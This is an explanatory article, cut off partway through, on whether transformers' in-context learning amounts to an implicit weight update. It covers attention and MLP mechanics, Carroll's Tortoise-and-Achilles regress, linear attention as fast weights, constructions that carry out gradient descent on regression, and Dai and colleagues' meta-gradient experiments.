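# In-context learning as an implicit weight update in transformers

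## Weights, prompts and two ways of having a rule

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better, or at all, because of examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A model given the lines "Japan: Tokyo", "Chile: Santiago" and "France: Paris", then "Egypt:", will most likely continue with "Cairo". These examples don't affect how it responds to its next, unrelated prompt.

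Several groups of researchers describe in-context learning as an implicit weight update, meaning a change to the model's weights that nobody makes but that would produce the same output as the prompt does. The term covers findings of quite different strength, from exact algebra to experiments on small networks. It also relates to an older question in the philosophy of inference about how having a rule written down differs from acting on it.

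### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model represents each token with an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) with hundreds or thousands of entries, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. The model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It writes longer text by adding one token and running again.

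A transformer passes its token embeddings through a stack of units called transformer blocks before making a prediction. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 of them. Each token position has its own vector, and each block adds something to that vector as it passes through the stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the blocks affect one another only through what they read from it and add to it.

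A block has two parts. Attention comes first and moves information between positions. Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$. An attention head, one of several such units working side by side, multiplies $x_j$ by three matrices to produce a query vector, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$ (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results). A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies by a fourth matrix, and adds the outcome to the residual stream:

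$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and if a block has several heads, their contributions add. The name "query vector" is confusing because researchers also use "query" for the new input that a model must answer, such as "Egypt" above. The two uses are unrelated.

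The other part of the block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix $W$, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix before adding to the stream:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_{\text{out}}\; g(W x_i)$$

The multiplication by $W$ matters for implicit weight updates because this is where everything attention has gathered from the prompt enters the MLP. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full computation, which also rescales the vectors before each part of the block, a detail one can ignore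 at first.

Attention is the only way information moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no blocks. It can predict the next token only from the present token, so at best it learns regularities such as "Obama" after "Barack". The last token of the capitals prompt is a colon, so any information the model has at that position about Japan, Chile or Egypt must have arrived through attention.

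The entries of all these matrices, from the embeddings to the unembedding, are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. An "open-weight" model is one whose weights are published as files that anyone can download and run. Activations are the vectors that the matrices produce during a forward pass, which is one run from input tokens to prediction, and they change with the prompt. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which has the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about a deposit. By the top of the stack the two vectors differ greatly, because attention has mixed in information from different neighbouring words. The literature calls the shares $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they depend on the prompt and so belong with the activations.

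### One rule, given three ways

Models get their weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the error on some training examples would change with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, contrasted two ways of getting a trained model to do a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes the weights. In-context learning puts the task into the prompt and, by the paper's definition, happens within the forward pass. The prompt may contain several worked input-output examples, called demonstrations (the paper typically used 10 to 100), a single demonstration, or only an instruction in words.

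In-context learning became widely known because of how much it improved GPT-3's accuracy. With the same weights throughout, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many. On a task of removing stray symbols from words, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and more steeply in larger models.

Mapping countries to their capitals is a convenient running example. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, use it to compare demonstrations with a rule stated in words in the prompt. Fine-tuning is a third way to give a model the rule.

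| How the rule arrives | What the model reads | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three demonstrations | Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt: | unchanged |
| Stated rule | Map a country to its capital city. Egypt: | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | Egypt: | changed beforehand, by gradient descent on country-capital pairs |

The expected answer is "Cairo" in every row, although the two prompts in the upper rows share only the query. None of the prompts contains "Cairo", so the model must have learned in training that it is the capital of Egypt. The prompt only tells the model which relation to use, here capital rather than currency or language. Unlike the stated rule, the demonstrations do not fully determine that relation. Tokyo, Santiago and Paris are also the largest cities of their countries, so a model that had inferred "largest city" would also answer "Cairo". It would go wrong only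 on a query like Australia, where the largest city is Sydney and the capital is Canberra.

One can therefore reasonably ask whether a model in this situation learns anything. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

### The Tortoise's notebook

Someone can read the rule "map a country to its capital city" without applying it. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895, shows how hard it is to get someone to apply a rule by giving them more sentences.

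Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers to tell him of a race-course that most people expect to finish in two or three steps, although it really consists of infinitely many. It takes a piece of reasoning from Euclid's first proposition and has Achilles write it in his notebook. In modern wording it runs:

- (A) Two things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
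- (B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. But the Tortoise says a reader might accept A and B without accepting that if they are true, Z is true. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as such a reader and use logic to force it to accept Z.

Achilles sees at once what is missing and asks the Tortoise to grant it:

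- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it down. Achilles thinks this settles Z, since Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another hypothetical, and that someone might accept A, B and C and fail to see it. So Achilles writes down D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D and still withholds Z. Achilles protests that logic would now "take you by the throat". The Tortoise replies that whatever logic is good enough to say is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, Achilles is still writing and the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise reckons that they have written a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

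The list never ends because each new entry makes another one necessary. However many statements the notebook holds, the Tortoise asks for the conditional "If all of these are true, so is Z." Once Achilles writes that down, the notebook holds one more statement, and a new, longer conditional is needed to cover them all. No such conditional can be one of its own conditions, so the notebook always lacks the one the Tortoise asks for next.

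Adding C, the first extra premise, was already a mistake. If Z follows from A and B, the argument was complete without C. If Z doesn't follow, C is false, and an argument that relies on it is no better than the original. The Tortoise has all the statements it needs but doesn't infer Z from them.

Philosophers still disagree about what the dialogue teaches. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to a volume of essays on it, report that Carroll received no response from logicians in his lifetime and that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution. The reply that bears most directly on language models is from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), who wrote in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, "Principles of inference are not extra premisses."

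### Premises and operative rules

We can draw a distinction from the dialogue without settling the dispute. A premise is content that a reasoner has available but needs a further step to use in reaching a conclusion. An operative rule takes a system from input to output with no further step needed to apply it. C in the notebook is a premise. A schoolchild who accepts A and B and goes straight on to Z has the operative rule, even if she has never put C into words.

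In a language model, text in the prompt looks like a premise. "Map a country to its capital city" is a string of tokens, and something has to apply it to "Egypt" before the model can output "Cairo". A second sentence telling the model to obey the first would also need to be applied. Carroll's regress is therefore a reason to think that some of what a model does rests on operative rules outside the prompt, and the weights are the obvious place for them. A forward pass multiplies vectors by $W$, with no step that treats $W$ as a statement and decides whether to act on it. After fine-tuning on capitals, the model outputs "Cairo" when given "Egypt:", with no rule in the prompt.

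The distinction between a rule in the weights and a rule in the prompt takes the arithmetic of the forward pass for granted and sorts the things that enter it. In the product $Wx$, the matrix $W$ is the operator and the activation $x$ is what it operates on. The Tortoise's objection can be raised against the weights too, since $W$ is only a table of numbers and a chip has to multiply by it, but the multiplication is not another entry in the table.

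The distinction between weights and prompts is less firm than it looks. Suppose the matrix $W$ and the vector $x$ are single numbers, with $W$ equal to 3, and a prompt changes $x$ from 2 to 4. The product rises from 6 to 12. Leaving $x$ at 2 and changing $W$ to 6 also gives 12, and everything after the multiplication is then the same in both cases. So although a prompt acts only through activations, its effect on the rest of the computation may be exactly that of a change in weights. The philosophical question is whether a rule that the model has just read comes to operate as weights do or remains a premise that the weights must use.

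### Three claims about reading as updating

Researchers who compare reading a prompt to updating the weights may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

One claim is that the model runs a learning algorithm on its prompt. The forward pass would then carry out something like the steps of gradient descent in its activations, with the demonstrations as the training data. This is a claim about mechanism, so it could be false even if the model's answers improve with every demonstration. In *Learning without training*, a Google Research study, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write that the claim's theoretical support comes from simplified transformer blocks trained on toy problems in linear regression, the fitting of a linear rule to data points. That support does not establish the claim for large models trained on ordinary text.

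A different claim is that a prompt's effect can be rewritten as a weight change. This applies the example of 3 and 6 to whole matrices. Dherin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable matrix added to $W$, a block without the prompt gives the same output as the original block with it. They call the update implicit because the hardware never performs it; the forward pass reaches the same output by a different computation. They point out that their description holds for any prompt, with or without demonstrations, and for any weights, including those a network has before training, when there is no meaningful learning to compare it with. The rewriting can therefore be exact in a model that runs no learning algorithm. It also doesn't settle the question about premises by itself, since a matrix that someone works out afterwards, for one prompt and one query, might only record what a premise did.

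The last claim is that the model compresses its prompt into a reusable vector. Davidson and colleagues build on a method that averages the outputs of a few attention heads over many prompts for the same task, then sums the averages into a function vector. The method then inserts this vector into a run whose prompt does not specify the task. If the model continues "Egypt:" with "Cairo", the vector has taken the place of the demonstrations. No weights change, even implicitly, and it is not obvious which side of Carroll's line the vector falls on. It is an activation, so later blocks still have to act on it. But it is no longer a sentence that something must interpret, and the same vector is meant to work for different countries.

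## How attention can carry out gradient descent on examples in the prompt

The claim that a transformer runs a learning algorithm on its prompt can be made exact for a simplified form of attention. With suitable weights, one layer of this attention produces the prediction a small model would make after one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. Small networks trained on the right kind of problem come close to this solution without having it built in. Both results build on an older observation about attention without softmax.

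### A matrix written by the context

Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the raw dot products between the query vector and the keys. If we also leave out the scaling factor and the output matrix, a linear attention head at position $i$ computes

$$\sum_{j} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i) \;=\; \Big(\sum_{j} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_i$$

The term $v_j k_j^\top$ is an outer product, the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is entry $a$ of $v_j$ times entry $b$ of $k_j$. The two sides are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. On the left, the head takes the dot product of the query vector with each key and sums the values weighted by those products. On the right, the head multiplies the query vector by a matrix $C$ built from the context tokens. $C$ doesn't depend on the query vector, so it is the same for every query that follows the same context. It acts as a weight matrix,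 although its entries are activations and were not set by training.

The idea of such temporary weights is much older than transformers. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace it to Christoph von der Malsburg, who in 1981 described a connection's effective strength as a combination of a slow part and a fast part that depends on the context. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber built two-network systems on this principle. A slow network learned by gradient descent to produce pairs of vectors, and the outer product of each pair changed the weights of a fast network as it ran. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention does the same thing, apart from a normalising factor in some versions. Each new token adds its own $v_j k_j^\top$ to the weight matrix.

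The matrix $C$ returns exactly the value stored with a key only if all the other keys are orthogonal to it (have a dot product of zero with it). A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal keys, so if more pairs are stored, they interfere with one another. Schlag and colleagues therefore changed the writing rule. Their version first reads out what $C$ currently returns for a key, then writes only a fraction of the difference between that and the new value. This is the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960, which has the same form as a step of gradient descent on a linear model.

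The two sides of the equation group the same terms differently, and each suggests a different account of a rule read from the prompt. On the left side, the head uses the demonstrations one at a time for each query, so the rule can be read as a premise. On the right side, the demonstrations are already combined into an operator that acts on the query, so the rule can be read as operative. Both sides give the same output, so we can't determine which description is right from the arithmetic of a linear head.

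The equality does not hold with softmax. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one by dividing by a sum that depends on the query vector, so no single matrix built in this way works for every query. The rewriting that Dherin and colleagues prove for ordinary transformers needs a new matrix for each query.

### One layer, one step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) links attention to gradient descent using demonstrations made of numbers instead of words. Each demonstration is an input vector $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$, and the task is to find a matrix $M$ such that $M x_i$ is close to $y_i$ for every demonstration. $M$ is the weight of a small linear model and is separate from the transformer's own weights, which stay fixed throughout.

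The small model's squared error over $N$ demonstrations is

$$L(M) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert M x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

(The paper divides this by $N$, which only rescales the step size.) Its gradient is $\sum_i (M x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$, so a step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient changes $M$ by

$$\Delta M = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - M x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

Every term of $\Delta M$ is the outer product of the error on one demonstration and that demonstration's input. The matrix $C$ has the same form, with errors as values and inputs as keys. A linear attention head can therefore compute the effect of $\Delta M$ if its weights extract the right values and keys from the tokens.

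Von Oswald and colleagues give such weights explicitly. Each token stacks an input on top of its output, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. The query's token holds $x_q$ and, in place of the unknown answer, $-M_0 x_q$, the starting model's prediction with its sign reversed. The matrices, in blocks, are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ M_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \alpha I$$

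where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices keep the input part of a token and blank out the rest. The value matrix computes $M_0 x_i - y_i$, the starting model's prediction minus the correct answer. Putting these into the formula for linear attention leaves the input part of every token as it was and changes only the output part:

$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} (M_0 x_i - y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta M\, x_j$$

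The lower part of the query's token becomes $-(M_0 + \Delta M)\,x_q$. Multiplying it by $-1$ at the end gives the small model's prediction after one gradient step.

Because the sign is reversed, the same operation works for every token. In each demonstration, the layer subtracts from the answer the part that the step has just accounted for, leaving the error that a further step has to reduce. A second layer with the same weights therefore takes the second step, and a stack of $K$ layers takes $K$ steps.

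Suppose the hidden rule is "double the number". The demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and $M$ is a single number $m$ that starts at 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises $m$ to $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the small model predicts 3 for the query. The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing $m$. It multiplies the query by each demonstration's input and output, adds the products and scales the sum, which gives $0.1 \times (3 \times 1 \times 2 + 3 \times 2 \times 4) = 3$ after the final change of sign.

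| | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Query token | Prediction | Equivalent $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 | 1 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| After three layers | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The correct answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining gap. The rate depends on the step size and the scale of the inputs. A step size of 0.2 would have reached $m = 2$ in one layer. With the original step size of 0.1 and inputs twice as large, (2, 4) and (4, 8), $m$ alternates between 4 and 0 and never converges. The step size is part of the transformer's output matrix, so changing the prompt cannot correct it.

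The four matrices contain a learning procedure that isn't specific to doubling, so they would work just as well on demonstrations of tripling. The number $m$ never appears among the activations, because the layer changes the answers stored in the tokens without ever writing down the small model's weight. Doubling therefore exists only in its effect on the query. In the terms of Carroll's dialogue, the construction's operative rule is gradient descent, which is encoded in the trained weights.

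### What networks learn when trained on regression

Even if matrices that carry out gradient descent exist, training may not produce them. To see what training does produce, researchers train small transformers from scratch on made-up regression problems. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the setup that most later work follows. For each prompt, the researchers drew a new random linear function of 20 variables, computed its value at random inputs, and trained the network to predict the next output from the input-output pairs so far. The network was a GPT-2-type transformer with 12 blocks and 9.5 million weights. They trained it only on these problems, with no text, using 32 million functions over 500,000 steps.

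A linear function of 20 variables has 20 unknown coefficients, so 20 demonstrations without noise determine it. Ordinary least squares, which picks the linear function with the smallest squared error, therefore reaches zero error with 20 demonstrations. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. The network can't have done this by recalling a function from training, because Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among all the functions it had seen would still have left an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different functions did about as well, although the best match among those would have left an error of 0.5.

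By the definition these experiments use, least squares counts as an in-context learner because it takes a set of examples and returns predictions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) note in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that transformers differ because training on many prompts can produce their learning algorithm. But high accuracy doesn't show which algorithm training produced.

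*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of trained networks with those of textbook methods. It used prompts on which the methods disagree, particularly those with fewer demonstrations than unknown coefficients. Many linear functions then fit the demonstrations perfectly, and least squares by convention picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Networks of 16 blocks, trained on functions of eight variables, closely matched this solution, with a squared difference below 0.01 between their predictions and those of least squares. Adding noise to the demonstrations moved the predictions towards those of ridge regression, which fits the demonstrations less closely to keep the coefficients smaller. The implied penalty on large coefficients matched the statistically optimal value for the amount of noise.

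The closest method also changed with the size of the network. Akyürek and colleagues varied the number of blocks on problems without noise:

| Blocks | Closest textbook method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

Varying the length of the vectors instead produced a similar shift. So the claim that transformers do gradient descent in context is too simple, even for linear regression. The networks that solved the task best behaved most like an exact solution, which gradient descent approaches only after many steps.

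Comparing predictions can also fail to distinguish two methods, as the doubling example shows. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives the weight $m = 10/(5+\lambda)$ there, so with $\lambda = 5$ it gives $m = 1$, the same as one gradient step. The two methods differ only on other prompts. With the single demonstration (1, 2), the gradient step gives 0.2 and ridge regression, still with $\lambda = 5$, gives 0.33. Matching predictions are therefore evidence of a shared method only across many varied prompts, and even then two different computations may produce nearly the same answers.

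Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that read quantities from another network's activations, to recover two quantities that a regression algorithm would need. These were the sum of each input times its output, which is 10 in the doubling example, and the least-squares coefficients. The probes recovered the sum from around layer 7 and the coefficients from around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. They did much worse at recovering the sum from a control network whose task had fixed coefficients, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, and the team calls this evidence preliminary.

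### Comparing the weights themselves

For a single layer of linear attention, the trained weights can also be compared directly with the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on problems with ten demonstrations and ten input variables, then tested it on 10,000 new problems. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step at the best step size. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices had the same pattern as the constructed ones. The correction is needed because doubling one matrix product and halving the other doesn't change the layer's output. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer with the same error as either.

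They also tested the layer outside its training conditions. On inputs from a wider range than in training, its error rose in step with that of gradient descent, which overshoots on larger inputs, as in the doubling example. When they applied the layer repeatedly, both methods diverged. After they damped both by a factor of 0.75, both reduced the error at the same rate. Shared failures are stronger evidence of a common procedure than shared successes, since any good method would get the easy cases right.

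Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, proved what the best possible single layer is. With inputs from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and linear attention, the weights that minimise the average error carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, and the prompt has $n$ demonstrations, the optimal step on the average error per demonstration is multiplied in that direction by

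$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For two directions with variances 4 and 1, the preconditioner's factors are 0.25 and 1 when there are very many demonstrations, so the step is shorter where the inputs vary more and the error surface is steeper. With ten demonstrations, the factors are 0.20 and 0.63. Both steps are shorter because a small sample is a less reliable guide. If all directions have variance 1, the preconditioner reduces to a single step size of $n/(n+d+1)$ for $d$ variables, and the layer is the plain construction. The theorem describes the best weights but does not establish whether training reaches them. Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett independently proved that it does for a single layer.

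Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with two or five linear layers beat the same number of plain gradient steps, and that a variant they call GD++ matched the networks much better. At each step, GD++ also multiplies the inputs by $I - \gamma XX^\top$, where $X$ collects the inputs of the demonstrations and $\gamma$ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the next step's progress more even across directions. For five layers, the team had to tune a separate step size and a separate $\gamma$ for each layer, and averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones no longer worked reliably. The evidence that the five-layer network carries out a particular algorithm is therefore weaker, since a method with ten adjustable numbers fits more easily.

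The theory for several layers is also less complete. Ahn and colleagues proved that weights carrying out preconditioned gradient steps are critical points, which are roughly points where the training error has no slope. The same holds for weights carrying out GD++ when all directions have equal variance. They had to set many entries of the matrices to zero in these proofs. They also proved that the error can have several critical points, so training could in principle stop elsewhere. In their experiments, three-layer networks reached an error near zero with weights close to the predicted ones and clearly different from those for plain gradient descent.

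The best algorithm may not be a familiar one. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, analyses a two-layer linear network whose layers share their weights, on problems with two variables. The best weights only rescale the gradient when there are fewer than 15 demonstrations, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more.

### Beyond linear regression

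A linear model can fit a curve if its inputs are transformed first. For example, $y = x^2$ is linear in the pair $(x, x^2)$. The MLP in a transformer block can transform the inputs in this way, and the attention layer after it can take a gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves and found that the trained network closely resembled an MLP whose last layer had received one gradient step. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives explicit two-part constructions of this kind, for ordinary prediction and for systems that evolve over time, and reports signs of the same mechanisms in trained networks. It leaves open the theory for richer classes of functions.

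Trained transformers go further than the constructions. Garg and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions that depend on only three of the 20 variables, on small neural networks, and on decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no tests. In the first two cases, the transformer roughly matched the specialised method for the problem. On decision trees, it did well from 100 demonstrations, while the standard methods did not. The decision-tree result is a striking example of in-context learning, but it is not evidence of gradient descent, because nobody has a step-by-step account of what the network does with the trees.

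Work from 2026 extends the step-by-step account itself, and it does so with ordinary softmax attention. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider classification, where each answer $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The small model is a vector $\theta$, and it classifies an example correctly when $\theta \cdot z_i$ is positive, with $z_i = y_i x_i$. They use the exponential error, which is the average of $e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}$ and penalises wrong or barely correct classifications most heavily. Dividing the gradient of this error by the error itself, with the sign reversed, gives

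$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta \cdot z_j}}\; z_i$$

The fractions are exactly softmax weights, so an attention head that compares $\theta$ with each example and sums the examples using those weights takes one step of normalised gradient descent. For regression, by contrast, softmax breaks the equality between attention and gradient descent.

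If two examples have $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 2)$, the starting vector is zero and the step size is 1, each example first gets a share of one half, so $\theta$ becomes $(0.5, 1)$. The first example now has the smaller margin, 0.5 against 2, and its share rises to 82% on the next step. Each step gives the largest share to the example with the smallest margin. Zhang and Cao prove that with more layers the direction of $\theta$ approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin, provided that some linear rule separates them.

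They also prove that training can find such a layer. They train a single layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent, and the resulting layer takes the normalised step instead. Applying this layer repeatedly gives the full algorithm. This training is more guided than rewarding correct answers. Unlike in the regression experiments, the network outputs the vector $\theta$ itself in a token of its own, so the small model's weights appear among the activations.

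*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies problems where feedback arrives round by round. In one of them, several experts each predict yes or no, and the learner makes its own prediction and then sees the correct answer. The weighted majority algorithm keeps a weight for each expert, multiplies it by a fixed factor whenever the expert is right, and follows the weighted vote. If the weights start at 1 and the factor is 2, three experts who have been right zero, one and three times have weights of 1, 2 and 8. If the first two say yes and the third says no, "yes" gets 3/11 of the vote, so the learner predicts no.

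Anand and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that does this exactly, in the limit where some of its heads attend only to the intended tokens. They add a token to the usual architecture that stores the logarithms of the weights and carries them from round to round. Softmax turns the logarithms back into weights as it computes the vote, and the update after each round only adds a constant to the logarithm for each expert who was right. A second construction carries out Q-learning, which estimates from experience how valuable each action is in each situation. A small network they trained with such tokens on expert prediction made fewer excess mistakes than two much larger language models that kept notes in words, though only the small network had trained on the task.

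### What the equivalence depends on

The one-layer construction needs each input and its output in the same token. In a normal prompt they are separate tokens, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", and must first be combined. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens and found that it matched one gradient step rather than two. Just before its error dropped, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. They infer that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long and succeeded only with softmax in the first layer. The need to combine tokens may also be why the one-block networks of Akyürek and colleagues, which received inputs and outputs separately, fitted gradient descent so poorly.

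The stacked construction also lets every demonstration exchange information with every other, whereas a language model's tokens receive information only from earlier positions. This restriction does not affect a single step, because the query comes last, but it changes the result of two steps. In the doubling example, if the first demonstration cannot receive information from the second, its remaining error after one layer is 1.8 instead of 1, and the second layer predicts 4.74 instead of 4.5. This prediction is closer to the correct answer, but the computation is no longer gradient descent on the whole set of demonstrations.

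For regression, the link to gradient descent is harder to establish with ordinary softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues made small changes to the architecture and found some alignment between gradient descent and networks with softmax, but it was weaker than with linear attention. Ahn and colleagues proved their results for linear attention and a variant that treats negative dot products as zero. They suggest that linear attention may still be a good stand-in for studying how real transformers train, because common training methods behave similarly on both.

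These results depend most on how the networks were trained. In every experiment, the network trained on problems of one family, often millions of them, and its weights came to encode a method suited to that family, including a step size for the expected range of inputs. The experiments show that a transformer's forward pass can contain a learning algorithm, and that training can produce one when the task calls for it. They do not settle whether a language model acquires anything similar, since it trains on text, where few passages look like regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that it does, but they expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

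## Whether language models trained on text do the same

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models learn from a prompt by gradient descent, which von Oswald and colleagues only hypothesised. But the two groups described gradient descent on different models. In the regression networks, it improves a small model $M$ that exists only in the transformer's computation. Dai and colleagues proposed that demonstrations act on the language model itself, as if a short round of fine-tuning had changed the weights of its attention layers.

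### Demonstrations as fine-tuning

Their argument starts from the same equality as the regression construction. If gradient descent trains a linear layer with weights $W_0$ on inputs $x'_i$, each with an error signal $e_i$ (how the layer's output should have moved, times the step size), the layer's output for a new input $x$ is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i\, x_i'^\top\Big)x \;=\; W_0\,x + \sum_i e_i\,(x'_i \cdot x)$$

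The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values, so the trained layer gives the same output as the untrained layer plus attention to its training examples.

Dai and colleagues read this equality backwards. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the demonstration tokens and $X$ those of the query's own tokens. Without softmax and the scaling factor, an attention head's output for a query vector $q$ splits into two parts:

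$$W_V X\,(W_K X)^\top q \;+\; W_V X'\,(W_K X')^\top q \;=\; (W_{0} + \Delta W)\,q$$

The first part is what the head would compute with no demonstrations, and Dai and colleagues treat its matrix as the initial weights. The second part comes from the demonstrations, and they treat its matrix as an update. The values $W_V x'_i$ take the place of the error signals, so they call these values "meta-gradients".

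The algebra is correct, but it does not show that the values are errors. In the construction for regression, the value matrix subtracts the correct answer from a prediction, so its output is an error. Here the values can be anything, and the split works for every linear attention head, whatever its weights or the text. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects on these grounds that the relabelling would make every transformer a gradient-descent learner. The case for Dai and colleagues' claim therefore rests on their experiments.

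They used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, which had trained on text in the usual way, and six classification tasks. Three ask for the sentiment of a sentence or review (SST2, SST5 and MR), one asks whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), one asks for the topic of a news article (AGNews), and one asks whether a passage supports a statement (CB). For each task, they gave the model up to 32 demonstrations in a prompt. They then took a fresh copy of the model and fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations, in the same order, with one step for each, changing only the key and value matrices. Finally, they compared the two with four measures:

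| Measure, averaged over six tasks | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, the share that demonstrations also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Similarity between the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity between attention scores on the query's own tokens | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
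| Rank correlation between attention to the demonstration tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0 for random attention |

The similarities are cosines, which are 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each of the three measures with a comparison value is above that value, and Dai and colleagues call the results strong evidence for their account.

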